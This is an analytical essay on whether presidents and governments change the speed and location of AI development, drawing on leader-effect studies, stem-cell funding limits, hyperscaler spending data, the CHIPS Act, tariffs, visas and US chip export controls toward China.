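One objection to using deaths is that the disruption a sudden death causes in government could itself affect growth. Jones and Olken tried to allow for this by starting the "after" period one or two years later, which weakened the result somewhat. Berry and Fowler avoided the problem by including every leader, however they left office. They measured how much of the variation in growth lined up with who was in power, then shuffled the leaders within each country a thousand times, as they had with the mayors. Only three of the thousand shuffles fitted the data better than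 the real order. The implied effect was again about 1.5 percentage points a year, so two quite different methods gave similar estimates.

Berry and Fowler found clear effects of leaders in countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy, weaker evidence in countries that had always been autocracies, and almost none in the 35 that had always been democracies. They suggest this may be because democracies choose similarly capable leaders. If so, a democracy that ended up with a very different leader could still see a large effect.

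Their results for American state governors are more useful for judging AI policy. Governors had no detectable effect on incomes or employment, but they did affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime. Differences between individual governors accounted for about 18% of the variation in property crime. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans barely altered these results, so governors of the same party must have differed from one another. An elected leader can evidently change what government controls fairly directly without detectably changing the wider economy. For AI, this suggests looking for effects on licences and safety rules before effects on total investment.

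Even where leaders matter, it is very hard to tell which ones do. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of about 650 who had served at least three years and had complete growth data, they could distinguish only about 45 from a leader with no effect. For the other 93%, the tenure was either too short for the noise to average out or so long that they couldn't separate the leader's effect from the country's. The obvious measure, average growth while the leader was in office, was so unreliable that assuming every leader had no effect gave smaller errors. Easterly and Pennings had to shrink a leader's growth record by a factor of about six to get a sensible estimate.

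They also question how much it helps to separate autocracies from democracies. They agree that autocrats vary more in quality, but growth in autocracies is so erratic that the effects of individual autocrats are no easier to identify than those of elected leaders. They rate Seretse Khama of Botswana as the most successful leader and Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president, as the worst. Foreign governments responded to the coup with sanctions that crippled Haiti's economy, so much of the harm attributed to Cédras came through decisions made abroad.

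*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates autocracies where one person holds power from those with working institutions. It used many measures of growth and autocracy, and wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the one-person regimes. Dictatorships with working institutions grew about as fast as democracies. The paper compares average growth, whereas Jones and Olken measured how much growth changes from one leader to the next, but both suggest that constraints on a ruler matter more than whether the country holds elections. The degree to which one person holds power in China is therefore important for judging what its leader can do.

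### Stem-cell research after 2001

Economic growth is only a distant comparison for AI development. The closest precedent for a president's decision changing a country's research is George W. Bush's limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured its effect in *Growing Stem Cells*.

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Scientists immediately saw their medical promise, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2000, under Bill Clinton, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research, opened the way to federal grants for work on existing cell lines and invited proposals. Al Gore and George W. Bush, the presidential candidates that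 autumn, had sharply different plans for the field. After Bush won, his administration put the proposals on hold. In August 2001 he announced that federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Private donors, companies and state governments could still fund any of this research.

To isolate the effect of this decision, Furman and colleagues compared research on human embryonic stem cells with a similar field that the policy had left alone. Counting American papers before and after 2001 would not have been enough, because science was spreading to more countries anyway and the attacks of 11 September 2001 might have disrupted American research in general. They chose RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, which also had its breakthrough in the United States in 1998 and seemed about as important in 2001. Laboratories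 could not easily move from one field to the other. They decided against using research on adult or animal stem cells as the main comparison because scientists who lost funding for human embryonic cells might have switched to it, so the policy itself could have made that field grow.

One study counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, separating American authors from foreign ones. If Americans fell behind foreigners by more in stem cells than in RNA interference, the extra gap is an estimate of the policy change's effect.

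In 2002 and 2003, American follow-on research in stem cells was 59% below the level this comparison predicted. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29% below. For 2007 alone, Furman and colleagues' best estimate was still about 21% below, but the margin of error was so wide that they could not distinguish the gap from zero.

The recovery happened while Bush's limits were still in force. It came mainly from the richest universities and from Americans who worked with scientists abroad. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. The institute had to keep work on embryonic cells physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but were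 unaffected afterward. State money such as California's $3 billion mostly arrived too late to start the recovery. The first state grants for research projects, from New Jersey, came only in December 2005.

This result only partly supports the offset premise. Private donors and foreign laboratories replaced much of what the government withheld, but it took them several years. The president's decision also moved research towards wealthy universities and international teams, even if it had little lasting effect on the total amount of research.

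There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. American output was already 51% below the predicted level in 2001, although Bush announced his policy only in August and papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty after the election, rather than the policy itself, may have deterred scientists. Either way, the election would have had an effect, but through a different mechanism. The estimate for 1999, before Bush was a candidate in a general election, was also low, though it is imprecise and the figure for 2000 was nearly normal. And because the method compares Americans with foreigners, it counts twice any work that moved abroad, as an American loss and as a foreign gain.

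AI developers depend much less on federal grants than stem-cell scientists did, so withholding public money would probably affect them less. Chip controls would be harder to get around, because a university rich enough to replace a lost grant still can't make its own processors.

### Companies that wait for the result

An election can also change investment before the vote. In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, Julio and Yook (2012) found that companies cut investment by an average of 4.8% in national election years, after controlling for growth opportunities and economic conditions. According to the Cato Institute (2011), their data covered 48 countries from 1980 to 2005.

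Companies cut investment before elections because waiting can be worth more than starting at once. A company that might build a factory this year or next loses a little by delaying. If the factory would be unprofitable under one candidate but not the other, waiting for the result can prevent an expensive mistake. Julio and Yook reported in an earlier version of their paper that the cuts were larger when elections were close and in industries more sensitive to politics, as this explanation predicts.

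State elections in America show the same pattern. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* (Jens, 2017) found that investment fell by 5% before elections for governor, and by up to 15% among the companies most exposed to politics. Close races are more common when the economy is weak, so Jens had to separate the effect of a close race from the effect of the economy. She used term limits, which make a race closer by removing the incumbent but are unrelated to the economy that year. This more than doubled the estimated effect of a close race.

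Investment usually recovers most, but not all, of its losses in the months after the vote, according to Tulane University's *The cost of political uncertainty* (2016). A burst of investment after an election can therefore mislead anyone judging a new leader, because it may consist partly of projects that companies had put off and would have started whoever won. However, Jens found that the size of the recovery depended on whether voters re-elected the incumbent, so it isn't entirely independent of the winner.

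These studies found that politics affects private investment. But AI companies' spending has been growing so fast that if an election made it 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, the effect would be invisible. Growth of 72% would become about 63%, a difference well within the normal variation from one year to the next.

### Why figures on AI investment rarely settle the matter

A worked example shows how large a leader's effect on AI investment would have to be to be visible in the totals. Economists usually measure such growth in logarithms because it compounds from year to year. Growth of 72% is a log growth of about 0.54, the natural logarithm of 1.72.

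Suppose that yearly log growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2. With average growth of 72%, about two years in three would then fall between 41% and 110%, which is a modest amount of variation for a young industry. Suppose also that each year is independent of the last. The average over a four-year term has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 0.2/√4, or 0.1. Comparing two terms combines the errors of both, so the difference between them has a standard error of

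√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

By the usual standard, a difference counts as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Here that threshold is about 0.28. To reach it, the new government would have to multiply or divide the yearly growth factor by e^0.28, or about 1.32. Growth of 72% a year would have to rise to about 127% or fall to about 30%.

A government whose true effect was exactly at this threshold would pass the test only about half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below it the rest of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the growth factor would have to change by nearly half. These figures also assume that years are independent, which is optimistic because a good year for investment often follows another. If the correlation between one year and the next were 0.5, the standard error would rise to about 0.18, and the smallest detectable change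 would rise from about a third to more than 40%.

Much smaller effects would still matter. A president who raised the growth factor by 10% a year would leave the country with 46% more AI investment after four years than it would otherwise have had. But her effect would be only about two-thirds of a standard error, so her term would look much like any other in the data. A researcher would need about seventy years of data under each kind of government to have a good chance of detecting it.

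A smooth line through an election is therefore weak evidence that the election made no difference. It rules out very large effects, provided nothing else changed at the same time, but a president could have added or removed hundreds of billions of dollars of investment without visibly changing the line. The same noise is also a reason to be sceptical when a president takes credit for a good year.

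### Four tests for a single case

There have been few changes of government, and AI will be very different before there are many more, so waiting for more data won't help much. Researchers can learn more from outcomes closer to the decision, such as the number of chips an agency licenses or the safety tests a law requires, because these vary less for reasons unrelated to politics. Four tests then help to decide how much of a change the leader caused.

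If a leader's decision caused a change, the change should come after the decision, and repeating the analysis with a false date years earlier should show no effect. But people may react as soon as they know who has won, as the early fall in stem-cell research suggests. For a policy that depended on the election, the day of the result may therefore be a better starting point than the day the policy was signed.

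To attribute an outcome to a leader, we should be able to trace the steps from the leader's decision to that outcome. Bush's stem cell policy barred federal money for research on new cell lines, and the institutions that recovered soonest were those best able to find other money. A claim that a president's general enthusiasm made developers work faster is much harder to check, even if it is true.

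To estimate what would have happened without a policy, researchers can look at other countries or similar fields that it did not affect. If AI investment rises equally fast in countries with and without a new government, the cause is probably something they share. Unaffected comparisons are hard to find for AI. When the United States restricts chip exports, for example, it changes what other countries can build, so their progress no longer shows what would have happened without the restriction.

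The other candidate's plans are usually the best evidence of what would have happened if voters had chosen differently. If both candidates promised the same policy, the winner's victory may have made little difference to it, even if the policy was important. If they disagreed, as Gore and Bush did over stem cells, the case for a leader effect is stronger. When the leader changed without a general election, researchers have to use the views of the predecessor or of rivals within the party instead. Promises are imperfect evidence because leaders break them and also do things that few people expected, such as Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China.

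## Whether private investment leaves governments anything to decide

The United States is the best place to test the premise that governments don't determine how much capital, chips and talent go into AI. American companies supply most of the capital, and the presidency changed hands twice while they were spending it.

### Spending and compute across two handovers

The capital spending figures below for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come from the blog Platformonomics' yearly *Follow the CAPEX* (the 2021, 2022 and 2025 editions) and its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 figures add up the most each company plans to spend, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The second series is from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which doesn't name the companies it covers. Both series include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

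| Year | President | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Vanguard total | Growth in Vanguard total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trump | $73.5bn | – | – |
| 2020 | Trump | $97bn | $97bn | – |
| 2021 | Biden from 20 January | $124bn | $131bn | 35% |
| 2022 | Biden | – | $159bn | 21% |
| 2023 | Biden | $127bn | $154bn | −3% |
| 2024 | Biden | $212bn | $241bn | 56% |
| 2025 | Trump from 20 January | $344bn | $416bn | 73% |
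| 2026 | Trump | up to $595bn | $777bn | 87% |

The three companies' spending did not visibly change course at either handover. It grew by 32% in Trump's last full year and 28% in Biden's first. The sharp change came halfway through Biden's term, when spending stopped growing and then surged. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, quoted by CIO Dive, dates the boom to the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

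Spending grew faster in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, as a supporter of Trump could point out, but some of that difference comes from using calendar years. Spending was flat until the spring of 2023, which kept that year's total high relative to the boom that followed and made growth in 2024 look slower. The quarterly figures that Epoch AI used show a steadier pace. Its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended a curve covering eleven quarters, seven of them under Biden, to predict that five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026. Four of the five, all but Oracle, now plan to spend up to $740 billion. With Oracle included, the total is probably a little above the trend, but well within ordinary variation.

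The handovers had even less visible effect on training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the amount used for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The data start too late to show much about the January 2021 handover. Growth slowed somewhat in 2025, but Epoch AI attributes this to a technical change. OpenAI had found that it could improve models with little compute in the later stages of training, so it used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips also slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but that slowdown began under Biden.

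Companies can't change course quickly, which weakens these smooth lines as evidence for the premise. Platformonomics recounts that Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut spending in the first year after ChatGPT, and that Google took more than a year to speed up noticeably. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so one started the day Trump returned to office would open in early 2027. Most of the spending in 2025 therefore followed from decisions that companies made under Biden.

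Microsoft also shows how easily an election can get the credit or blame for a company's decisions. In late 2024, while renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI, it slowed construction and gave up gigawatts of planned leases. It reversed its guidance to investors a quarter later. If Harris had won the election, many people would have blamed her for the pause.

### Subsidies for chip factories

The CHIPS Act was Biden's main attempt to put public money into the hardware behind AI. Congress provided the money in 2022, but the Commerce Department had to set up an office and review applications, and it made its first award only in September 2024, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Biden left office four months later with most of the money unpaid, which gave his successor considerable leverage over the companies waiting for it.

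Trump called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025 and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress kept it, and his administration continued to make awards but changed their terms. GAO later found that after July 2025 the Commerce Department funded nine new projects and amended the awards of 14 companies. The department also began to consider whether a company would give the government shares in return. By then it had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.5 billion in direct funding.

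Intel's award changed the most. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise*, the government took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion of CHIPS money that it exchanged for more than 274 million shares. This turned a grant into an investment, whereas Biden's officials had not asked for a stake.

Other parts of the programme were cut or expanded. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion that Biden's officials had set aside for Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national chip research centre. The department still funds some research, including up to $389 million for four companies in October 2026 (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). The budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. Companies must start construction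 before 31 December 2026 to get it (Congressional Research Service, *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*). *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a wider shift from subsidising chip foundries to supporting the whole range of technology used for AI computing.

The direct payments are small beside private spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $13.1 billion about every twelve days in 2025. But the act was meant to change where companies make chips, and it may have had more effect on that. TSMC, which had kept its most advanced production in Taiwan, announced a $12 billion Arizona plant in May 2020, under Trump. It raised the plan to $65 billion in 2024, when Biden's officials offered it a grant, and to $165 billion in March 2025, under Trump again. Nvidia's first Blackwell wafer, the silicon disc from which its newer AI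 chips are cut, came out of the Arizona plant that October. Customer demand also grew enormously over those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the expansion was due to each of the three administrations and how much to demand for Nvidia's chips.

### Federal land, permits and electricity

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to have AI data centres built on federal land. The order required the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each and lease them to private developers, who would pay the full cost and bring enough new clean power to match the data centres' needs. The centres were to be running by the end of 2027.

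Trump left Biden's order in force for six months. His Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four in July, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, with the same target of 2027. On 23 July he replaced the order with his own, which still offered federal land but dropped the clean-power condition and directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews. It covered projects that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. Neither order provided funding, because only Congress can appropriate money.

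A president of the other party thus kept the idea of using federal land but dropped the environmental condition. The difference between the two orders might seem small to someone who cares only about speed but large to people living near a new gas plant.

States and utilities make most decisions about electricity, but the federal government can help or get in the way, and Trump's administration has done both. It ordered ageing coal plants to stay open, starting with one in Michigan in May 2025, and in November it lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy that reactor's power in September 2024, before the election, so the loan supported a project that a private company had already made possible. But the budget law cut short Biden's tax credits for wind and solar farms, even though solar panels and batteries made up most of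 the capacity developers were adding to the grid. The net effect on data centres will depend on how fast gas turbines and reactors, which are both slow to build, can fill the gap.

### Taxes and tariffs

Companies normally deduct the cost of a server from their taxable profits over several years. Trump's 2017 tax law let them deduct all of it at once until the end of 2022. After that, the share they could deduct immediately fell by 20 percentage points a year. The 2025 budget law permanently restored the full immediate deduction for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. This is estimated to cost about $363 billion over ten years across all industries.

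Suppose a profitable company bought $100 billion of servers in 2026. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting the full price immediately saves it $21 billion in the first year. Under the old schedule, it could have deducted 20% at once plus the first year's ordinary allowance on the rest, 36% in all, which would have saved about $7.6 billion. The law leaves the company with an extra $13.4 billion that year. Most of this gain is temporary, because the company would have claimed the remaining deductions later. With future savings discounted at 7% a year, the change is worth just under $2 billion, or about 2% of the price of the servers.

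A 2% discount can't explain a boom of this size, and spending began to rise sharply in 2023 and 2024, while the deduction was shrinking. But the extra cash from the deduction may matter more now. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large companies was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by only 23%. By the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez examined were spending more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Companies in that position have to borrow or raise money elsewhere, and a first-year tax saving reduces how much they need.

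Tariffs could have had a much larger effect on the price of servers. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced import duties on almost every country, including 32% on goods from Taiwan, where many AI servers come from. Chips were exempt, and nine days later he exempted servers too. When he put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, he again exempted those bound for American data centres. His 50% duties on steel, aluminium and many copper products did make data centres more expensive to build, but the chips inside cost far more than the building.

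Both sides can cite the tariff exemptions as evidence. The exemptions suggest that a president who liked tariffs more than any of his recent predecessors still gave way to the AI industry's needs. They also show that he could have made the industry's main input much more expensive but chose not to.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump stood with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. They said they would begin spending $100 billion immediately. The project would look like a very fast result of the election if it were dated from this announcement.

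Most of the Stargate project predated its announcement at the White House in January 2025. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer called Stargate that might cost $100 billion. The developer Crusoe started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, that June, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the announcement that buildings there were already under construction. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had also already promised to invest $100 billion in the United States, but he did so in December 2024, standing next to Trump at Mar-a-Lago, so his promise is harder to separate from the election than the construction in Texas is.

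The government put no money into the venture. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help it get electricity, and his attention may have helped the partners raise money, though they had strong reasons to seek it anyway. By September 2025 OpenAI and its partners had named five more sites, bringing their plans to nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion. We could credit Trump with some of that growth only if we found a permit, power connection or investor that the project would have lacked without him. The dates alone suggest that the project would have gone ahead under Harris.

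Trump had little influence over Stargate's construction in Texas but much more over its branch in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, which the partners announced in May 2025. The branch needed American licences to import its chips, and a rule from Biden's last week in office would have capped such exports. Trump's administration dropped that rule days before the deal.

### Researchers and research grants

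The idea that private investment leaves governments nothing to decide is weakest on talent, because governments decide who may enter a country to work. Six of the eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 transformer paper were born outside the United States. Trump suspended new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers, in June 2020, and Biden let the suspension lapse in 2021. Biden's 2023 AI order told officials to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country, initially for a year. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars.

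Companies that offer a researcher millions of dollars can afford the fee, but many universities and young companies can't. Officials also exempted foreigners who switch to an H-1B from another visa while already in the country, so a student finishing a doctorate at Stanford could take a job nearby without the fee. But fewer students may get that far, because the number of new international students at American universities fell by 17% in the autumn of 2025, after months of delayed visas and new restrictions. The total fell by only about 1%, because students who had arrived in earlier years were still there.

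A small calculation shows why this takes so long to matter. Suppose that a tenth of a country's AI researchers leave the field each year, that an equal number join, and that half of the newcomers are foreign. A policy that reduces foreign arrivals by 30% reduces all arrivals by 15%. After *t* years the workforce is smaller by

15% × (1 − 0.9^*t*).

The shortfall is 1.5% after one year, about 5% after four and nearly 10% after ten. If the next president immediately restored arrivals to their old level, it would shrink by only a tenth each year. Students add a further delay, because someone who decided against an American doctorate in 2025 would have finished it around 2031, two years after Trump's term ends.

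Basic research takes even longer to show results. In the late 1970s, the US Air Force began funding research at the University of Massachusetts in which Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The method became central to language models more than forty years later, too late for anyone judging Jimmy Carter's technology policy in 1981 to have counted it.

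For 2026, Trump proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds most federally supported computer science at universities, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress gave it $8.75 billion. But the agency had cancelled more than 1,600 grants in 2025, so some research groups lost their funding midway through a project, and students who left the field as a result may not come back.

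These delays make comparing one presidency with the next nearly useless for judging policies on talent and science. A president who drives researchers away may look harmless, and her successor may get the blame. If AI models take over enough research, a shortage of people could matter less by the time it appears. Until then, private labs will keep hiring people whom governments admitted or trained.

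### Did policy follow the money?

On the determinist reading, politicians have mostly adjusted to an investment boom they didn't start. Spending took off before either party had a policy for data centres. Biden's order came two years later, Trump kept much of it, and both wanted more building. When tariffs threatened to raise the price of servers, the government changed them.

The opposing view is that companies could invest this much only because governments let them. Washington set no limit on the size of a data centre and kept chip imports cheap, and many states offered tax breaks. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gave up almost $1 billion in sales tax for them in a single year. Because every administration has allowed this investment, a chart of it shows no break when leaders change, and the government's role is easy to overlook.

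American spending totals can't show which account is right, because both predict a smooth line as long as every government is permissive. The useful evidence comes from places that refused to allow new data centres. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019, partly because they were using about 7% of its electricity, and resumed in 2022. Developers went across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing markets in Asia. Singapore's government clearly changed where companies built, but it probably had little effect on how much they built in the region.

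A refusal by the United States would be a harder test. CIO Dive reports that the country has 55% of the worldwide capacity of the largest cloud companies' data centres, up from 52% three years earlier. Few other places could quickly supply that much power. Britain and the European Union are using public money to attract or build AI computing because private companies have built so much less there. If Washington imposed a moratorium on new data centres, some projects would move to the Gulf or Canada, but others would wait or never happen. The idea has political support, since many voters oppose data centres near their homes and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025.

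The premise therefore holds up fairly well for the speed of AI development under the presidents Americans have had, and probably would have under the main candidates who lost. This doesn't show that governments cannot change that speed. The premise is also weaker for where AI is developed, which subsidies, visas and chip licences visibly affect.

A future president may find it harder to stop the AI investment boom but easier to weaken it. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including $1.3 trillion in leases that haven't yet begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Some of the leases run for 30 years, and not all of the money is for data centres. Contracts on this scale create the kind of momentum Hughes described in electric power, because companies would owe much of the money even if a new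 president discouraged further building. But companies that could once pay for everything with their own cash now need lenders, who consider interest rates, tax law and the chance that a government will refuse a permit.

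## Whether rivalry with China forces one policy on chip exports

If rivalry leaves leaders no choice about AI, this should be easiest to see in chip exports. Officials in Washington can allow or refuse each sale, so presidents can control exports, and both parties have treated China as America's main rival since about 2018. Presidents who faced China within the same few years should then have made similar decisions about which chips it could buy.

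### Competition between states since 1820

There is good general evidence that competition speeds up the adoption of new technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how fast the amount in use per person grew each year, which gave more than 90,000 observations.

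They judged how competitive the world was by how evenly power was spread. For each country they averaged its share of six world totals (population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use) and combined the shares into an index of concentration:

√((Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*))

Here *s* is a country's share and *n* is the number of countries. The index is 0 if all countries are equally strong and 1 if one country has all the power. Milner and Solstad argue that when power is spread evenly, more countries can challenge one another, so a government risks more by letting established industries block new technology.

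When the index was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, technology use grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over twenty years, use would roughly triple at the faster rate and grow 2.3-fold at the slower one. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are little help against a foreign threat, made the effect about 20% larger.

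Their example is Sweden's railways. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had refused to pay for a railway. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, it voted for large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

This supports the rivalry premise as a claim about averages. It is much weaker evidence about particular governments, because the main statistical model, with all its variables, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in adoption. The study also found no link between concentration and the pace of invention. It covers whether countries adopt a technology themselves, whereas export controls concern whether to sell one to a rival. Milner and Solstad say their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such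 as the machines used to make chips, because a few powerful states can agree to withhold it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear technology. A world dominated by two powers also counts as concentrated on their index, so the contest between America and China may not be the kind of competition that speeds adoption.

### Six years of tighter controls

Before 2018, American policy let companies throughout the chip industry sell a range of products to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The first Trump administration began to change this by adding Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei could still order chips from TSMC, so in 2020 the Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC, which depends on American machines, stopped supplying Huawei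 that September. The restrictions on SMIC followed in December.

Biden's officials applied the same legal tool to a whole country, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* pointed out. Their rules of October 2022 scored each chip by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed its connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to China as the A800.

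In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about connections, which made the A800 illegal to sell without a licence. It also began counting performance per square millimetre, to stop companies getting round the limit with many smaller chips. The new rules extended the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is much better for running a finished model than for training one. In December 2024 Biden's officials restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

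| Chip | Score | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 5,000 | 2 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4 | Stopped April 2025, allowed again that July |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Eligible for licences since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6 | Eligible for licences since January 2026 |
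| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8 | Still above the limit |
| Huawei 910C | 12,500 | 3.2 | Made in China |

A week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The rule exempted 18 close allies and limited most other countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years unless they met extra conditions. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

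Up to this point, the record fits the rivalry premise well. Trump and Biden disagreed about most things, but both tightened the chip export controls.

### Trump's second term

At first Trump restricted chip exports more than Biden had. In April 2025 his officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. But in May, just before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, his officials announced they would withdraw it. They argued it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

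Trump toured the Gulf the same week and announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Biden's officials had required licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf since 2023 and had granted them slowly, because they feared China would get access to the chips. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. Carrying this out took longer, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company.

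In July Trump reversed the H20 decision, three months after making it (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

The H200 followed in December. Trump would let Nvidia sell the chip to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can collect its share through a tariff on imports. Most of these chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The tariff on advanced chips that Trump introduced in January covers the same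 performance range, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such sales to China with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip had to score below 21,000 for processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received.

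The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the 879,000 chips approved by the end of May 2026 included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says have links to the Chinese military. The approval records carry the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

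Officials then tightened the rules for Chinese companies outside China. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* reports that when officials stopped enforcing Biden's worldwide rule in May 2025, they may have led exporters to think that Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could buy the most advanced chips. In May 2026 they issued guidance that such sales still needed a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that on 16 November they restricted sales to overseas data centres and began to require new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Biden's rule would have covered all five countries. Trump tightened controls just before a meeting with Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), whereas in 2025 he had loosened them soon after one.

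### What forecasters expected

Several analysts predicted Trump's policy before he took office, which makes their forecasts a fair test because they could not fit their explanations to the result. Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024) said he was likely to strengthen export controls further. The Foreign Policy Research Institute predicted in May 2024 that either Trump or Biden would keep using them widely to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips. Friedland expected no rollback.

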